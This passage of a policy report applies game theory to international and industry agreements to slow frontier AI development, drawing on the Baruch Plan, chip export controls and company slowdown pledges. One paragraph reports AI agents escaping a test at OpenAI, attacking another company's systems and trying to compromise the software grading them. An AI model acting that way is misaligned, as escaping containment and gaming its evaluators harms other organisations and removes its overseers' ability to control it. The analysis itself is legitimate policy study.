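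Barrett and Dannenberg also tested the five-state game on students in Germany, who played in groups of five for small sums. When one player's vote was enough to link trade to restraint, 19 of 20 groups tried the link and 15 of them reached full or nearly full cooperation. When trade was worth only 1 per partner, all 20 groups tried it and fewer than half succeeded. In a third version, with trade still worth 1, the link took effect only if four of the five voted for it, and those four then had to restrain. About three quarters of the groups adopted the link, and those groups succeeded. A treaty can set a similar condition by requiring a minimum number of ratifications before it takes effect.

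Players do not always choose the rules that would help them. Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, let groups choose between a prisoner's dilemma in which full cooperation paid each player 10 and a tipping game in which it paid 8. Every group that chose the tipping game cooperated fully. Half of the groups never moved to it, apparently drawn by the higher payoff, which they then failed to reach. Kyoto's negotiators similarly chose flexible limits on all gases over narrower rules that members could enforce.

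### What members could withhold from a reckless developer

A treaty on a dangerous technology would need a reward that outsiders want and cannot easily get elsewhere, and that members can withhold without hurting themselves much. The table gives a judgement of four possible rewards for an AI treaty.

| Reward | Who could withhold it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Chips already sold keep working for years, and outsiders can smuggle them or build their own |
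| Access to the best models | The companies that own them | Anyone can download capable Chinese models |
| Markets for AI services | Any large economy | It hurts companies more than military programmes |
| Shared benefits, such as new medicines | The leading developers | Few people would believe a threat to withhold medicines |

Nuclear technology provides a precedent. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which later refused nuclear supplies to countries without full inspections. India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build an arsenal. The group still exempted it in 2008, because the United States wanted India as a partner. The restrictions gave many smaller states a reason to stay in the treaty, but the group did not maintain them against a large state that was willing to wait.

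A reward of this kind would probably work similarly for AI. Many countries want American chips and can't realistically build the most advanced systems themselves, so they might accept safety rules in exchange for supply, and once enough had joined, the rest could follow. A state that expects to win a decisive advantage would be much harder to keep in an agreement. In the RAND model described earlier, with a prize of 8 and a shared cost of 1, a state gains only 1 by racing against a restrained rival, so losing a modest amount of trade would deter it. If the prize were 200, it would gain 49. Nordhaus's club fails at $100 for the same reason: the gain from staying out grows while the penalty stays the same.

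Withholding chips from a state, unlike imposing tariffs on it, also makes it less likely to win the race. If a shortage cut the boost that racing gives to its chance of coming first from 25 percentage points to 2, it would gain only 3 by racing, even with a prize of 200. Withholding chips also protects the states that do it, as the ban on CFC imports would have done, so the threat is easier to believe than one that hurts everybody.

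### Chip export controls as leverage

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced chips, and the machines for making them, to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a broader rule that divided countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, China and other adversaries could not buy at all, and most countries faced a cap that their companies could exceed by meeting security standards. The rule was closer to the Montreal Protocol's design than anything else governments have tried in AI, although its standards addressed theft and diversion, not the pace of development. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before it took effect, partly out of concern that it would offend friendly countries.

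Supporters of the chip controls argue that they give Washington something to offer that Beijing wants. The founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on chips, not a lack of money. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, and in July it allowed them again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to an agreement on Chinese rare-earth magnets. So chips did win a concession, though one unrelated to safety. If Beijing values an end to the shortage that highly, an American government could offer it in return for inspections or a limit on training runs.

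Opponents reply that the controls have convinced Beijing that Washington wants to hold China back whatever China does. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". China's later conduct fits this reading. It banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States in December 2024, began requiring licences for several rare earths in April 2025, and announced much wider controls that October. The two governments then agreed to suspend some of their newest restrictions for a year. In August 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 chip even though Washington had allowed its sale, which suggests they preferred to build up Chinese suppliers.

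Both arguments have force, but the comparison with the ozone treaty supports the critics' view of how Washington has used the controls. A non-member could escape the Montreal Protocol's import bans by meeting the treaty's limits. Washington has never said what restraint in AI would earn China better chips, so the controls give China no reason to choose restraint. They do give it a reason to develop its own chips, and each success reduces what Washington can offer later. CFC substitutes belonged to members' companies, so outsiders had to trade with members to get them, whereas China is developing its own substitutes for the restricted chips.

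The United States has recently loosened its chip export controls, again without requiring China to limit what it does with the computing power. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case. Washington is therefore giving up some of its leverage for money, and China has little reason to believe that a future offer of chips in exchange for restraint would last longer than the earlier rules did.

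## Whether the leader will stop and the laggard will agree

Two governments might fail to agree on a halt if one is ahead, even if they agree about the danger, can inspect each other and have something to trade. The laggard may think a halt would lock in the other side's lead, while the leader may think a halt on equal terms would give that lead away. The United States and the Soviet Union had this problem with atomic energy in 1946, and the United States and China have it with AI.

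### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the first resolution of the UN General Assembly created a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons, which only the United States then had. That March a State Department committee under Dean Acheson published a plan that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had done much to shape. The plan expressed doubt that inspectors could police national atomic industries, because the same plants could serve peaceful and military purposes. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any mine or plant outside the authority's control would then be a breach in itself, just as a single banned missile was later a breach of the INF Treaty.

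President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. When he addressed the commission on 14 June 1946, Baruch added that violators must face severe punishment and that no member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working, and he set no date for that.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. Every state would first sign a ban on atomic weapons and destroy its stocks within three months, which in practice meant that the United States would disarm.

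| | American plan | Soviet counter-proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | An international authority takes over mines and dangerous plants | All states ban the bomb |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up last | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Detecting a breach | The authority runs the dangerous plants and inspects everything else | No international inspection at first, then an offer in 1947 of periodic visits to declared plants |
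| Punishing a breach | The Security Council, with no veto | Each government, under its own laws, and the veto stays |

American actions that summer did not make the offer more convincing. The US Navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, and in August a new law stopped the government from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. On 30 December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not pass the Security Council because the Soviet Union had a veto there. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb 32 months after the vote.

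### Whether a deal was possible in 1946

Some accounts of the episode blame distrust, and especially Baruch's additions. Acheson thought the punishment clause would give Moscow a reason to refuse and add nothing useful, since punishing a great power meant war however the Security Council voted. The Soviet offer of inspections in 1947 suggests there was some room to negotiate, although visits to declared plants would not have revealed secret ones.

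Other evidence suggests that neither government wanted a deal the other could accept. Stalin had set up his crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and the first Soviet reactor started up five days before the commission voted. The historian David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case. Truman told Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. The historian Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither side would take the risks that the other's terms required.

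The two explanations correspond to different games. Suppose Stalin valued a world without atomic bombs at 3, a world in which both countries had them at 2 and a lasting American monopoly at 0. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb work before the United States gave up any bombs. If q is the chance that the United States would then keep its word, accepting was worth 3q and refusing was worth 2, so Stalin should have accepted only if he put q above two thirds. With these values the game was a stag hunt, and more trust could have led him to accept. If he instead valued a world in which both countries had bombs at more than 3, he should have refused even if he was certain the United States would keep its word, and the game was deadlock.

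The United States needed even more trust to accept the order of steps Gromyko proposed, because its alternative to a deal was better. If it refused, it would keep its monopoly for some years and then share the bomb with the Soviet Union, for a payoff of perhaps 2.5. To accept, it would have had to be more than 83 per cent sure that the Soviet Union would not secretly build bombs after the American ones were gone. That much confidence would have been unwarranted, given the biological weapons programme that Moscow later hid.

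The Soviet programme's early start doesn't prove that Stalin would have rejected every deal, because a state in a stag hunt also races if it expects its rival to cheat. But the evidence for a missed agreement is weak. It consists mostly of American doubts about Baruch's wording, and dropping the veto clause would not have settled the dispute over who went first. Splitting the bargain into small steps, as Oye recommends, would not have helped much either, because neither country could take back the information it gave up, whether a survey of Soviet territory or American technical knowledge.

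### Companies that say they cannot stop alone

Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to do so unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world would be less safe. Under its new policy, it would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The first condition makes some sense. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, the danger depends on how far the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research, so a firm that is behind can't reduce it by slowing down.

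Two developments that summer made a slowdown seem more urgent. AI systems began to contribute much more to building their successors, and in July about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, hundreds of them attacked another company's systems, those of Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and tried to compromise the software that was grading them. OpenAI then paused part of its training and its work on its next model. This shows that a company can stop alone for a while after a serious enough incident.

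Later that month 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI research done by AI systems. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, pointed out that the statement asked governments to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one immediately. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms for a slowdown before the government got involved. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement.

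On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress now. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He now believed an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

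1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026). So the companies moved fastest on the step that required nothing of their rivals. Admitting evaluators makes a slowdown easier to check but doesn't slow development itself.

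Amodei also argues that competition can make companies safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he writes that many people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then take more interest in the practice. In terms of this report's first table, new recruits add to the payoff for restraining alone. But practices that attract recruits tend to be small sacrifices compared with giving up a lead, and Amodei admits that staying ahead speeds up the whole field, though it also gives Anthropic more influence over other companies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this influence isn't worth the faster pace because safety standards are still far too low.

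### Why a pact between companies needs a government

If companies can't slow down alone, they could agree to do so together. Continuations, a blog, argues that this would suit them commercially, since their customers are years away from making full use of current models while the cost of building new ones keeps growing. But such a pact is risky under American law, because the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal in itself, and Holland & Knight, a law firm, doubts that any safety argument would change that. The legal risk would be lower if the companies shared safety research and each set its own timetable, but then nothing would stop one of them from going faster.

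Amodei asked for government mediation or waivers from these laws. On 18 September, six days after his essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* reports that Altman had already said in July that a slowdown must not feel like collusion or like companies writing their own rules.

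Some critics think an agreement to slow down would be a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies, which can't afford the lawyers and auditors, and that some of the evaluators have ties to Anthropic. These are good reasons for a government to choose the evaluators and exempt small developers, but weaker reasons to reject a limit on how fast the most advanced systems are developed, since a start-up is unlikely to be building those. Customers would still lose out if the leading companies faced less pressure to improve their products or cut prices, so the case for a slowdown depends on the danger being large.

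A law that applied to every company would remove the legal problem and the fear of falling behind other American firms, but the government has not passed one. In The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* (2026), Bharath Reddy explains that companies cite their competitors as the reason they can't hold back, and governments cite rival countries as the reason they can't set limits. A company that wants to slow down needs Washington to restrain its competitors, and Washington refuses because of China. Joe Benton, a safety researcher who left Anthropic, says in Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) that staff feel their companies are "trapped in a race", in which stopping would only hand the work to less conscientious people.

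Washington could restrain American companies more easily than it could restrain China. It has courts, inspectors and fines that could make racing unprofitable for the companies whenever it chose, but nothing comparable to use against China. A lead over China would also give it some time to restrain its own companies without Chinese consent.

### How much time a lead can buy

*America First*, a post on the blog MTS Live, considers whether the United States could slow down alone, since in its view no other country can produce the most advanced models. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and slows to half speed, while China continues at the original American pace. China catches up after a year. In that year American companies do six months' worth of work, so safety researchers get six months more than they would otherwise have had. The gain is the same whatever reduced speed the United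 States chooses. If the lead is G months and the new speed is a fraction g of the old one, the lead lasts G/(1 − g) months, and the extra time is (1 − g) times that, or G months.

A leader can therefore gain at most as much time as its lead. Ted Cruz estimates the United States' lead at six months, which is half of Amodei's lower figure of one extra year. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei recognises this limit on slowing down among democracies.

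If China can manage only a fraction v of the full American pace, the extra time grows to G(1 − g)/(v − g), as long as v is larger than g. With a six-month lead and the United States at half speed, the extra time rises from 6 months to 10 if v is 0.8, and to 30 if v is 0.6. This is why Amodei's plan combines a slowdown with strict export controls on chips. Even without controls, slowing American companies might slow China, to the extent that Chinese developers depend on copying American advances.

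But controls that make the slowdown safe for Americans also make it look like a trap to China. Amodei wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible while everyone slows down. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which left the American bombs until last, and this suggests that China might also object. Amodei's offer is in one way worse for the laggard, because Baruch at least promised that the United States would eventually give up its advantage.

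### How the governments replied

China's Foreign Ministry answered Amodei within days, saying that "narratives of threat" only disrupted the global governance of AI, according to CBS News. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to curb China's development and preserve an American monopoly, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Yet Xi Jinping had warned in June of a "loss of control" of AI, and said in July that countries must work together to keep it under human control. Beijing publicly objects to a slowdown on American terms but does not deny the danger. That resembles a stag hunt more than deadlock, although a leader's warnings are easy to make, and the Soviet Union endorsed a ban on the bomb while it was building one.

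President Trump, who had dismissed the danger and insisted on winning, did not ask Congress for limits. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies with the most advanced models:

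- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, and that prevent them from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said that the companies should police themselves. According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the accord contains no penalties and says only that it may make sense to turn the measures into law "over time". The firm compares it to the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023. Like any treaty that only records good intentions, the accord leaves the payoffs unchanged.

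Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed the accord two weeks after he shared a conference programme with Amodei and argued against slowing down, telling developers to "run as fast as you can" (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026)). He could sign because nothing in the accord conflicts with that advice. Barrett's model of treaties would predict this, since agreements that require almost nothing are the easiest to join. The audits could still be useful later, because a government that wanted to limit the speed of development would need people who could tell whether companies were complying.

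Amodei proposed a law in November that would require risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators, prevent AI systems from improving themselves without limit, and control the pace of the most advanced development. But he called a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and agrees with him, although the six-month estimate suggests little room for error.

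### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi have discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. After the first, in Beijing in May, China announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, but the White House did not confirm this. Before the second, in Washington in late September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and the White House then announced steps to set up both. After the third, in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks mentions this.

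The incident channel is the most concrete result. If an American AI agent accidentally attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Neither country gains from such a misunderstanding, so both have reason to use the channel without the threat of a penalty, unless a government wants to hide an embarrassing failure. Reddy considers this kind of cooperation the most feasible, followed by common methods for testing models and checks on who can use models with dangerous hacking abilities. None of these measures would limit how capable the models become.

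Some specialists advise the two governments not to start with a slowdown. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a slowdown "might not be the right frame" for China, and suggested starting with shared cybersecurity practices and joint work to keep AI from terrorists. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests that each country reduce the risks from its own systems for its own security, whatever the other does. That works for dangers that fall mainly on the country that causes them, such as an AI agent that damages its owner's networks. For a shared hazard, each country would still do too little, because it would ignore the harm to the other.

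### Whether a close race favours a truce

If China catches up, the two countries will no longer be leader and laggard. Many Americans concluded from the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 that the United States had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025) drew the opposite conclusion in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish against an opponent ten miles away should run, but two runners who start at the same line should agree to cancel the race.

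Their argument depends on a country losing more from defeat than it would gain from victory. Suppose a truce, which preserves today's balance, is worth 0 and winning is worth 1. If losing is worth −3, both sides want a truce until the leader's chance of winning passes 75 per cent. If losing is worth −1, any country with a better than even chance prefers to race, and only exact equals would consider a truce. The risk of a disaster that harms both countries makes a truce attractive over a much wider range of odds. The table gives the chance of winning at which a leader stops wanting a truce if a race may also end in a disaster worth −5 to each country.

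| Cost of losing | No shared disaster | 15% chance of a shared disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 94% |
| 3 | 75% | 97% |

A country that wants a truce may still break it, because the case for a sprint is strongest once a truce is in place. Roussel and colleagues give a formula for how much a country's chance of winning rises if it secretly races while its rival holds back. The figures below use the same assumptions as before (σ at 0.1, and a sprint worth 0.15 of capability).

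| Gap between the countries | Leader's gain from sprinting alone | Laggard's gain from sprinting alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 points | 32 points |
| 0.2 | 9 points | 26 points |
| 0.5 | under 1 point | 2 points |

When the two countries are nearly even, both have the most reason to sign a truce and the most to gain by breaking it. With a moderate gap, the laggard is more likely to break it. With a very large gap, neither gains much by speeding up, but the leader is so likely to win that it may not want a truce either. A close race is therefore a good time for an agreement only if each side can detect a breach quickly, and AI companies' internal research is among the hardest things to inspect.

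Goldstein and Salib consider another objection, that a lead in AI may compound. If being 5 per cent better brings 5 per cent more power, being 10 per cent better might bring 20 per cent more. They reply that this makes racing most attractive to a country that is already ahead, since the first 5 points of lead bring 5 points of power and the next 5 bring 15. Countries that are level gain the least from each extra investment, and a rival can cancel the gain by matching it. But a government that looks further ahead will count the whole 20 points, and a rival can match only the investments it can see. The objection has also become stronger since they wrote in March 2025, because AI systems now do much more of the work of improving AI.

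One proposal is for the United States and China to build the most advanced AI in a joint laboratory, with an American and a Chinese chief executive and equal shares of control and profit. Both countries would get each advance at the same time, and inspectors would only need to establish that no other laboratory had better AI. Acheson's committee proposed something similar in 1946, with one international authority running the dangerous nuclear plants. Moscow expected its opponents to outvote it in that authority. Equal control would prevent this, but a country that was six months ahead would have to give up its whole lead.
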